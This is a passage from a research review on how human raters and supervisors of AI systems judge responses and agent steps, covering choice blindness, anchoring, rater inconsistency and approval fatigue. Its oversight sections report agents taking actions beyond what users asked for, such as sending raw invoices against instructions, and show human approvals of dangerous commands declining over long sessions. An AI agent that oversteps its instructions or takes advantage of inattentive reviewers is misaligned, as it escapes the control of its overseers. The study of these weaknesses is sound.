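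They built a simple text measure for each of seven qualities. For safety, for example, they counted phrases expressing caution. They then tested whether people who considered a quality more important also gave more weight to its measure. On average, people who rated a quality one standard deviation more important gave its measure only 0.09 points more weight on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.25. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, even though the survey had not asked about length.

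This suggests that stating a priority did little to make people reward these features of the text. But the measures were crude, and only two of the seven clearly matched what participants perceived. Cautious phrases, for instance, were almost unrelated to how safe a response seemed.

Chen and colleagues found a clearer link between people's stated priorities and their scores when they used other participants' opinions of the model that had written each response. People who gave creativity a high priority, for example, tended to give higher scores to models that others found creative. Across the seven qualities, the average effect was 0.93 points. The survey may have led people to act on their stated values, or the same lasting tastes may have shaped both their survey answers and their scores. Every participant took the survey first, so there is no comparison group that scored responses without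 it.

The order of the survey's questions about priorities had no significant overall effect on the answers. Each participant saw these questions in a random order, and a question's place in the list changed its average answer by at most 1.4 points out of 100. This result doesn't show whether taking the survey changed the later scores.

Participants wrote comments after each conversation, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Requests written just after a conversation had no detectable link with the weight participants gave length in that conversation.

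This pattern may suggest carryover, because a lasting taste for short answers should affect the scores in both conversations, while a written complaint can influence only later scores. But people may be most likely to complain about length when the answer they liked best was long, which would hide their usual taste in that conversation. One conversation is also a noisy measure of anyone's taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores in more than half of the cases where they had rated two similar prompts.

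### Conversations that continue from the chosen response

When a conversation continues with the response the rater chose, that choice can affect later comparisons in three ways. The chosen response becomes part of the model's input, and the model may imitate its style, so a rater who picked a short answer may get two short answers next time. The rater's next message also depends on the content of the chosen response. Finally, the rater may want to be consistent with the earlier choice. For example, someone who chose a response that attributed a car problem to the battery may favour a later response that builds on that diagnosis.

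The first two influences would remain if a new rater took over the conversation, because they come from its text. The wish to stand by an earlier choice should disappear, since the new rater didn't make that choice. Comparing new raters with the original ones could therefore help separate what raters carry over from their earlier answers from the effect of the conversation.

Broukhim and colleagues made a similar comparison between the scores of the original PRISM participants and those of their own raters, who had only read the conversations. Of the 100 exchanges, 64 had earlier turns. On average, the original participants' scores were 0.41 points lower than those of the raters who read the responses as text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taking part in the conversation doesn't seem to have made people score responses much higher or lower overall.

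However, two groups can give the same average score and still make different choices. If participants raised their score for the response that fitted their earlier choice and lowered the other by the same amount, the average would not change. Detecting this would require checking whether the original participants favoured responses that fitted their earlier choices more often than the outsiders did.

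Chen and colleagues also examined later turns in PRISM. Up to four models answered a participant's first message, but from the second turn on, participants compared two responses from the same model. The features that participants generally favored in the first turn correctly predicted their later preferences in 54.8 percent of 17,908 pairs. Length still mattered, though its weight fell from 5.56 to 1.84 points. These results suggest that broad tastes persisted across turns, but the weights are averaged over all participants, so they don't show whether a person's first choice influenced the next.

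A more direct experiment would continue some randomly selected conversations from the response the rater rejected, and the rest from the response the rater chose. New raters would take over half of the conversations in each group. If the original raters favored the style of their first choice more than the new raters did, the text of the conversation could not explain the difference. However, the original raters might already have preferred that style, so the new raters would need to have made the same first choice in a separate copy of the conversation.

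Continuing only from chosen responses also means that the reward model's training data will contain many follow-ups to responses raters liked and few to responses they rejected. This imbalance would exist even if every rater judged each turn independently.

### Explaining a choice

Some projects ask raters to justify their preferences. HelpSteer2 annotators did so in writing, and the annotators in India recorded a spoken reason. Having to explain a choice may make people more careful, but it also gives them a stated view to defend in later comparisons. The reasons they give may also not be the real ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason.

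In 2005 Johansson and colleagues showed that people will explain choices they didn't make. Participants chose between photographs of faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly switched the photographs before asking participants to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the switches at the time. When they missed a switch, many confidently explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

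False feedback about a choice can also change what people choose next. Wu cites a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues that misled people about which face they had chosen, and the false choice carried over into their later ones. The flaw that Chen and Risen found in older research on choice and preference cannot easily explain this result, because an existing preference should have led people back to the face they originally chose.

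### Swapped choices between AI responses

Wu adapted this method to preference comparisons. Fifty online workers each saw 20 pairs of responses side by side and picked the better response in each pair. The pairs came from a public dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. On ten of the trials, a new page then showed one response, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why they chose it. On four of those ten, the page showed the response they had rejected.

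Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 swapped trials (9 percent), and 39 of the 50 participants never pointed one out. In one example, a participant had chosen a response explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page instead showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

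The written reasons give a more mixed picture than the headline figure. Wu sorted them by which response they described.

| Written reason | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9.0% |
| Described the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

Participants clearly adopted the swapped response as their own choice in only about a fifth of the trials. In about a third, they gave reasons that fitted their real choice. Wu interprets this as implicit memory of the original choice. But these participants may have remembered their choice well and written about it without reading the page closely. In that case, they missed the swap because they were sure what they had chosen, which is nearly the opposite of a weak preference.

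Some participants may have noticed the swaps but kept quiet. In all, 40 percent showed some awareness of them, including nine who did not object during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. A paid worker who sees the wrong response may assume they clicked the wrong button, or may not want to cause trouble.

Wu argues that silent awareness makes no difference to AI training, because a rater who notices the swap and doesn't object produces the same corrupted label as one who doesn't notice. But a normal pipeline doesn't swap raters' choices. It records the original click, and this experiment doesn't show that the original click was wrong. The 91 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how many preference labels are wrong or how often raters would change their minds. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but those experiments tested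 the effects of such errors, not how common they are.

The experiment suggests that many raters can't reliably identify their own choices once the comparison has left the screen. If a developer asked raters to confirm their earlier choices, they might approve most of those that a software error had reversed. The result also matters for projects that train models on raters' written reasons, because a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the rater had that reason when choosing.

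The layout probably made the swaps easier to miss. The explanation page showed only one response, without its A or B label, so participants had to remember a text they had just read once. Professional platforms often keep both responses visible, as Wu acknowledges. Some pairs may also have been hard to tell apart. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. If many of them had no strong preference or were clicking carelessly, it is less surprising that they accepted the other response.

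The sample is small but large enough to show that most swaps went unnoticed under these conditions. Wu's margin of error, from 86.2 to 94.2 percent, treats the 200 trials as independent, but each person contributed four, and all 18 detections came from 11 people. Allowing for repeated trials by the same person widens the margin to five or six points either way. A larger uncertainty is whether experienced raters, working on longer responses in a subject they know, would notice more swaps.

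Language models did most of the coding of the written reasons. Two of them agreed perfectly on whether each participant had pointed out the swap, which is a simple judgement. Under the strict criterion used, a participant who criticised the displayed response without saying it was the wrong one counted as not having noticed. Deciding which response a reason described was harder. Wu checked those classifications by hand, and a second review by three more language models reclassified 13 of the trials in which participants had seemed to adopt the swapped response. That is a large correction for a category that ended up with 42 trials, so the 21 percent figure is less certain than the 9 percent.

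Wu's participants did not judge the swapped pairs again, so we don't know whether false feedback changed their preferences between AI responses, as false feedback had for faces. A follow-up study could show participants both responses again a few days later and ask them to choose. If people who had explained a swapped choice switched from their original choice more often than people who had explained their real one, the false feedback would have changed a label that a developer might collect.

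## What happens when one person oversees an AI over a session?

A rater can label tweets in any order without changing the task, but a programmer supervising a coding agent has to judge its steps in sequence, because later steps build on the ones the programmer has already allowed. Each answer also affects what the agent does next, and refusing a step might seem to contradict earlier approvals.

People sometimes change how they teach a robot just because they believe it is learning from them. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people interacting with robots. In some of them, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but people still exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing as if it were learning.

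Researchers can't shuffle the steps of a task the way they shuffle tweets. If approvals rise over a session, the person may have become less careful, the AI may have improved, or the later steps may have been easier. The clearest evidence therefore comes from experiments where researchers scripted the AI's behaviour.

### Correcting an AI's suggested labels

To save time, developers often have an AI suggest a label for each item and ask a person to accept or correct it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested in *Bias in the Loop* whether the first few suggestions affect how people treat the later ones. They had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports, though the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first three suggestions were all correct for about half of the workers and all wrong for the rest.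 Everyone then checked the same seven additional suggestions, four of them wrong, in random order.

The first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how workers handled the other seven. The two groups were about equally accurate on those, and about equally likely to accept a wrong figure. Workers who had started with three errors rejected correct figures slightly more often, but this could be chance. The researchers had expected an effect. In an earlier study by Nourani and colleagues, people relied more on a system and made more mistakes when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

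Beck and colleagues suggest that workers either had firm beliefs about AI that three examples couldn't change, or considered each suggestion afresh. A survey a week earlier somewhat supports the first explanation, since people with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures. A third possibility is that many workers didn't notice the early errors and so had no reason to trust the AI less. Nobody told them which figures were wrong, and they caught only 31 percent of the errors that required an understanding of the labelling rules, compared with 82 percent of simple slips such as swapped digits.

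The sample was large enough for the null result to be informative. In the same experiment, there was a statistically significant difference in accuracy of only 2 percentage points between workers who had to type in the right figure after rejecting a suggestion and workers who didn't. A lasting first impression that changed accuracy by much more than that would probably have shown up. But the task had only ten items, and the software didn't record the order in which each worker saw them, so the researchers couldn't test whether each suggestion affected the judgment of the next one.

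### Giving feedback to a learning agent

People who train an agent tend to judge it against its own recent performance. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). The dog walked the course three times. On the first two walks, some workers saw it cut through the green squares, some saw it take a detour around them, and some saw it take the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, all the workers saw it take the detour.

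The first step of that third walk was the same for everyone, but its average rating was 9.8 from workers who had seen the dog cut through the green squares, −18.3 from those who had seen the detour, and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route. Workers seem to have rewarded improvement and punished the lack of it. Ratings after the best route were no harsher than those after the detour, whereas a simple contrast effect would have made them the harshest. The researchers had also told workers at the start whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", so the ratings may reflect that description as well as the two earlier walks.

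Feedback of this kind is called policy-dependent, because an agent's policy is its current way of behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that it can be a good way to teach, and describe it with a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, and V(s) is the expected future reward if it behaves as usual. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10. While the dog nearly always crosses the green squares, V is about 0 and the detour earns +5. Once the dog nearly always takes the best route, V is about 10 and the detour earns −5. The best route then earns about 0, because that is what the dog usually does.

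This fits the observation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) that real trainers become less likely to praise good behaviour as it becomes routine. An algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed score for each action may treat their silence as a sign that the action has become worse. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH to treat feedback as an advantage instead. But *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH could perform poorly even with this type of feedback, and proposed a corrected version.

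The newer *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a physical robot. Sixty people supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and they could push the arm to a different place whenever they thought it was about to fail. They believed it was learning from them, but its movements were scripted. Over 64 trials, one version of the robot was set to fail 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent.

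People missed 2.8 percent of the better robot's failures and 11.3 percent of the worse robot's, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust the better robot and overlook its failures. People also interrupted 9.8 percent of the better robot's successful attempts, compared with 2.0 percent of the worse one's. The researchers suggest that people expected more of the better robot and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue is a less likely explanation, even though people supervising the worse robot had three times as many failures to correct, because participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

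Both experiments suggest that the same behaviour can get different feedback depending on what the agent did before. This is useful if the feedback is meant to show the agent whether it is improving, but misleading if a developer treats each rating as a grade for the action, or each lack of a correction as approval.

### Approving an agent's steps

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

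This 12-point drop is much larger than the changes Beck and colleagues found over 50 tweets. But Anthropic does not report randomizing when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most human approvals with an automated check, although this doesn't make the counts wrong.

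The drop also doesn't show that testers felt bound by their earlier approvals, because someone who has stopped reading will approve a dangerous command whether or not it fits with earlier answers. The gambler's fallacy would predict the opposite trend, since a refusal should seem overdue after 50 approvals. If it affected these testers, something else outweighed it.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything it proposes.

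Approvals can also rise over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Reviewers approved the code in 30.1 percent of the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8 percent of the later half. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. Reviewers also commented on specific lines 22 percent less often in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

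Yu and colleagues interpret the drop in comments as a sign of habit, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents should still inspect the code as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write. Better code would therefore produce both more approvals and fewer comments. All the agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not directly measure their code's quality.

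Experienced users may also supervise differently. According to Anthropic data reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let the coding agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 percent of the agent's steps to about 9 percent. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Users who refuse fewer permission requests are therefore not necessarily overseeing the agent less overall.

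Asking people for fewer approvals doesn't guarantee more careful ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants reviewed every action individually. Others first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The people who set rules answered about 11 requests instead of 18, but the share of the seven excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower.

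The people who set rules in advance mostly chose "ask", and they then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. Thinking about the rules beforehand may have made them feel that the agent was already under control. But the two groups' screens differed in several ways, so the experiment can't establish the reason.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such permissions. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. An agent trained on the last hour of a long session could learn to treat actions the user approved without checking as actions the user wanted.

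### Judging a debate over several rounds

In AI debate, two debaters argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. The aim is to help people supervise AI systems on questions they can't answer alone. In 2023 Michael and colleagues tested the method with human debaters, who argued about stories the judges hadn't read. The judges estimated the probability of each answer as the debate went on, and chose the right one 84 percent of the time. When a single adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy was 74 percent.

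A judge who has said "80 percent" after the first round has a stated position to defend in the second. The experiment compared debate with advice from one side, so it doesn't show whether early estimates made judges slower to change their minds. Researchers could test this by asking half the judges for an estimate after every round and the other half for one only at the end.

Changes in a judge's estimates could also help show whether the judge is holding on to earlier ones. A judge who uses all the evidence so far can't predict the direction of the next change, because any predictable change should already be in the estimate. Suppose a judge starts at 50 percent and the first round justifies 80, but the judge moves only halfway, to 65. If the second round adds no new evidence on balance and the judge again moves halfway to 80, the next estimate will be 72.5. Across many debates, judges who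 hold on to their earlier estimates like this would tend to keep moving in the same direction, while judges who overreact would tend to move back.

### Three pressures from older experiments

Agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one later, which is known as the foot-in-the-door effect. Familiarity with the organisation explains little of the effect in Freedman and Fraser's 1966 experiment with the questions about soap. Of the women who had only heard about the organisation in the first call, 28 percent agreed to the home visit, about half the rate among women who had answered the questions.

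In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. Only 17 percent agreed without an earlier request, but 76 percent did if they had accepted a tiny sign about safe driving two weeks before. Nearly half agreed even if they had instead signed a petition about keeping California beautiful. A different person made the second request, so people weren't simply trying to please someone they had already helped.

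Later experiments usually found a much smaller effect. In 1983 Beaman and colleagues combined the existing studies and found a small average effect, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the opposite effect. Reviewers are also doing a job rather than a favour for a stranger, so the size of the effect in doorstep experiments is a poor guide to its size in code review.

People can also put more into a failing course of action because they chose it, which is called escalation of commitment. In 1976 Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All the students then heard how that division had performed and split another $20 million between the two divisions. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it gave it about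 $13 million on average, while those whose predecessor had chosen it gave it about $9 million.

Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. In 1993 Armstrong and colleagues found little sign of escalation in seven comparisons with 365 people. A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues found that, on average, people escalated more when they were responsible for the first decision. Escalation would matter most when an approved step goes wrong. For example, a reviewer who allowed a faulty database change may be too willing to approve a risky repair, because undoing the change would mean admitting the mistake.

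Finally, people may return favours to a computer. In 1997 Fogg and Nass had people search for information with a computer that was either helpful or unhelpful, then asked them to help a computer by comparing colours. People did more work for a computer that had helped them than for a different computer. In a study published in 2000, Youngme Moon found that people gave more intimate answers to a computer that had first disclosed something about itself.

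These experiments are old, as is the technology they used. In a related study from the 1990s, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when they were asked for the rating on that same computer. Heyselaar repeated that study in 2023 and found no such politeness towards desktop computers, but suggested that it might still occur with newer technology. People may be more likely to return a favour to a chatbot that converses fluently than to a desktop computer, but it is still a guess whether a user's thumbs up is partly a returned favour.

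The table separates the influences that researchers have tested with people supervising an AI or a robot from those that are extrapolations.

| Influence on a later judgment | Evidence from overseeing an AI or robot |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first three suggestions | Tested in a large experiment, with no effect found |
| The agent's recent performance | Tested with a virtual dog and a robot arm; people were stricter with better performers |
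| Number of earlier approvals | Refusals of dangerous commands fell, but the timing may not have been random |
| Agreeing to a small request first | Extrapolated from requests to householders |
| Responsibility for an earlier bad decision | Extrapolated mainly from simulated business decisions |
| Returning a favour | Extrapolated from people helping or confiding in older computers |

### The doubtful twelfth step

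Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. A reviewer has approved eleven steps, and each has worked. The twelfth would delete an old table that another program may still use. The reviewer could approve it to stay consistent with the earlier approvals, but approving it could also be reasonable, because eleven successful steps are evidence that the agent is reliable.

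To see how much evidence eleven good steps provide, suppose the reviewer starts out thinking the agent is equally likely to be careful, with 1 percent of its steps wrong, or careless, with 20 percent wrong. A careful agent would get eleven steps right about 90 percent of the time, and a careless one about 9 percent. After seeing eleven good steps, the reviewer should therefore be about 91 percent sure that the agent is careful. The chance that the next step is wrong falls from 10.5 to 2.7 percent.

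Suppose that wrong steps are ten times as likely as correct ones to look this doubtful. The chance that the deletion is a mistake is then 54 percent for someone who knows nothing of the earlier steps, and 21 percent for someone who has seen the eleven good ones. A 21 percent chance may be low enough to approve a step that is easy to undo, though not one that could destroy customer records.

The eleven approvals themselves do not change this calculation. The risk is still 54 percent if the reviewer clicked "approve" without checking whether the steps worked, or if the first eleven steps were so easy that even a careless agent would have got them right.

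A developer can look for commitment by giving the twelfth step to fresh reviewers and showing half of them a record of the first eleven steps and their results. Those who see it have the same reason as the original reviewer to trust the agent, but no approvals of their own to defend. Staw's students who inherited a predecessor's choice were in a similar position.

Another group could watch all eleven steps live while someone else approves them. They would spend as long on the task as the original reviewers, so comparing the two groups would help separate the effect of approving the steps from the effect of sitting through the session. The percentages in the table are invented to show how a developer could read the results.

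| Reviewer | Approve the twelfth step |
|---|---|
| Approved the first eleven steps | 80% |
| Watched while someone else approved them | 70% |
| Fresh, with the record | 65% |
| Fresh, without the record | 40% |

With these figures, the record accounts for 25 points of the difference between the first and last groups. Watching the session adds 5 points, perhaps through fatigue or a better understanding of the task. Having personally approved the earlier steps adds the remaining 10, the part that commitment could explain. A developer who compared only the original reviewers with fresh reviewers who had no record would see a 40-point gap and could mistake all of it for bias.

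Fresh reviewers who haven't seen the session record can also miss dangers that only the record reveals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what is in the file.

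The researchers had 80 volunteers judge similar requests without having approved any of the earlier steps. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's instructions, the exact details of the action and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5 percent, and took a median of 39 seconds instead of 16. Each version had only 20 volunteers, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The history made people more suspicious in these cases, whereas in the database example it gives them a reason to trust the agent.

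The comparison can also mislead because reviewers who approved all eleven steps may be more lenient than average, since stricter reviewers stopped the agent earlier. The remaining reviewers would then approve the twelfth step more often than fresh reviewers, even if their earlier answers had no influence on them. To avoid this, the developer can assign people to the groups at random before the session begins and make the first eleven steps so clearly acceptable that almost everyone approves them.

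The developer should also use both harmless and harmful versions of the twelfth step. If approving the earlier steps helped reviewers understand the task, they should approve more of the harmless versions and fewer of the harmful ones than people who only watched. Commitment would lead them to approve more of both. If each person judged one final step, it would take about 140 people in each group to reliably detect even the 15-point gap between the original reviewers and the fresh ones with the record.

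## Does a consistent answer show a real preference?

A developer who can't arrange fresh reviewers or control groups may settle for checking whether people give the same answer twice. This tests whether the answers are reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives the same result, but not whether they are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. A rater who always prefers the longer response is reliable, but the answers aren't valid if the developer wanted to know which response is more accurate.

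Two raters can also answer consistently while judging different qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could give the same answers when asked again, so a repeat test would not reveal this difference.

In classical test theory, as Chew and colleagues explain, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than error. Researchers can estimate it by measuring twice if the errors are independent. Consistency pressure breaks this condition, because someone who repeats an earlier answer to be consistent also repeats whatever error it contained.

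### When the second answer is a copy

Suppose a rater slightly prefers response A to response B and picks it 60 percent of the time. If the rater judges the pair twice, independently, the chance of picking A both times is 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6), and the chance of picking B both times is 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). The two answers therefore agree 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the rater chose by coin toss.

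Now suppose that in half of the repeats the rater remembers the first answer and copies it. The copied answers always agree and the others still agree 52 percent of the time, so overall agreement rises to 76 percent. The rater's preference is no stronger than before, and A still wins 60 percent of the time on both occasions. But a developer who assumed that the repeats were independent would infer from the 76 percent agreement that the rater picks the favoured response 86 percent of the time.

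A rater who has forgotten an earlier answer can still repeat it by remembering a reason, such as "I went for the shorter one". Asking for the reason wouldn't show whether the preference is real, since people in the choice blindness experiments explained choices they had never made.

### Coherent arbitrariness

Answers can also be consistent with each other when something arbitrary determined the first one. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. A random draw could turn either answer into a real purchase.

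Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the great majority valued the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. Their offers put the products in a sensible order, even though a meaningless number had shifted all of the offers.

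Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices and treat their first decision as a precedent. A student whose digits are 25 might consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the ordinary wine. If she says yes to $25, she can hardly refuse the better wine at that price, so her highest offers for both must be at least $25. Her later answers follow logically from a first answer that could have been either yes or no.

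Unfamiliarity with the products doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to an unpleasant 30-second tone, so they knew what it sounded like before they named the payment they would need to hear it again for various lengths of time. Those who had first considered a hypothetical payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents among those who had considered 10 cents.

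Later studies found weaker effects on prices. The general phenomenon, called anchoring, is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds an average difference of about 0.8 standard deviations across 1,280 comparisons of high and low starting numbers, and the difference remains large after a correction for unpublished null results. But Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the evidence on preferences as inconsistent. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early experiments. The effect was larger when the starting number was not random, perhaps because people reasonably took such a number as a hint about the price. The threefold gap in the keyboard offers is therefore larger than the usual effect.

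The order of the students' offers may also reflect real preferences. Almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, whatever their digits were, so the arbitrary number affected the size of the offers more than it affected this ranking. That is somewhat reassuring for preference comparisons, because a rater who scores everything 20 points too high still ranks the responses correctly.

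Rankings of unlike things may be less reliable. Students with the lowest digits offered slightly more for the chocolates than for the ordinary wine ($9.55 versus $8.64), while those with the highest digits offered less for the chocolates than for the wine ($20.64 versus $27.91). Each group had only about 11 people, so this reversal could be due to chance. But people could plausibly know which of two wines is better without knowing how much wine a box of chocolates is worth. Many comparisons of AI responses involve a similar trade-off, such as one between a brief answer and a thorough one.

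Quality checks that reward rankings without contradictions can pass raters who have no real preference. Suppose a rater with no strong view happens to choose the briefer answer in the first pair and treats that choice as a precedent for later pairs. Another rater happens to start with the more thorough answer and does the same. Both pass the check with opposite rankings, although each ranking follows from an arbitrary first choice. A third rater, who weighs every pair on its merits and contradicts an earlier choice once, fails. As Ariely and colleagues note, someone who remembered all their earlier choices and wanted to avoid contradictions would never produce one, whether or not they had a stable preference.

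A developer could check whether a rater's first answer sets a precedent for later ones by randomly varying the first pair. If raters who start with different pairs end up with systematically different rankings, their rankings depend partly on which pair they saw first.

### Choices repeated after three days

Raters are often inconsistent. In the three-day repeat study of AI memory, people preferred the same response again in only 68 percent of comparisons. One might have expected more consistency, because people were comparing answers to their own questions and the researchers had used a language model to select pairs with substantial differences.

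*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also divides the results by the strength of the first choice. People who had called a response "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74 percent), and those who had called it "slightly better" did so in 17 of 29 (59 percent). The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. The researchers nonetheless tested their reward model only on the "much better" choices.

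The other 32 percent of the comparisons included some where people answered "about the same" the second time, as well as reversals. Someone who picked one of the five options at random would have repeated a preference only 40 percent of the time, so the 68 percent rate suggests weak preferences rather than random clicking. Some people may have remembered their earlier choices, in which case the rate would have been lower if they had judged each comparison afresh.

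### Different scores for identical exchanges

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM's slider scores. They searched for similar prompts from the same person and counted a conflict when the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 136 conflicting pairs. But in 71 of these the responses were not identical, and a person who scores two different responses differently isn't necessarily being inconsistent.

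Their estimate that the median rater's scores conflicted more than half the time probably has the same problem. It appears to come from a pool of about 44,000 pairs. Based on the counts in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the opening turns alone should contain about 42,000 pairs of rival responses to the same prompt. If these make up most of the pool, many of the apparent conflicts are just preferences for one response over another.

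Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. Scores within a pair differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers read the cases and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Interpretation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no real preference but gave a score anyway | 25 |
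| Constructed preference | The rater formed a judgment on the spot, and different considerations came to mind each time | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the response or misunderstood the task | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater had a real view that was not yet firm | 1 |

The researchers classified scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as a constructed preference. The answer could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about them. This pattern is weak support for the categories, because the researchers used the type of content to assign cases to them.

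The 44 cases also can't show how common such swings are, because the researchers selected only cases with a gap of at least 15 points. Kirk and colleagues had examined a different set of 44 cases in which one person scored identical responses, without requiring a gap. The two scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. But most of those duplicates arose when two models gave the same answer to the same prompt, so both copies were on the screen together. Anyone who noticed that they were identical had an obvious reason to match the scores. The small gaps are therefore weak evidence of whether a person would give the same score a week later.

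Some of the large swings in scores could come from contrast, since the same first-turn response could have appeared beside different responses on different occasions. A person might score a plain greeting high beside an error message and low beside a warmer greeting. They would be failing to score each response on its own merits, but the swing wouldn't be evidence that they had no preference.

The slider itself may explain other inconsistent scores. Kirk and colleagues found an unusual number of scores at exactly 50, where the slider stayed if nobody moved it. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe include a score of 50. In one, a participant thanked the model for its advice, and the same reply about investing money received scores of 100 and 50. The model probably produced two identical responses in one turn, and the participant moved only one of the sliders.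 The participant is unlikely to have typed the same thanks in two conversations and got the same reply.

To rule out these explanations, a researcher would need to check which responses were on the screen each time and whether the participant had moved the slider. Without that check, the 44 cases show that identical text can get very different scores, but not that most of those scores reflected no preference.

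### Removing inconsistent raters

For judgments about harm, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely harmless) to 100. Each person scored each prompt only once, so Ghafouri's team compared prompts with similar meanings. They considered three pairs of prompts equivalent, and 16.7 percent of the paired scores for these prompts differed by more than 30 points.

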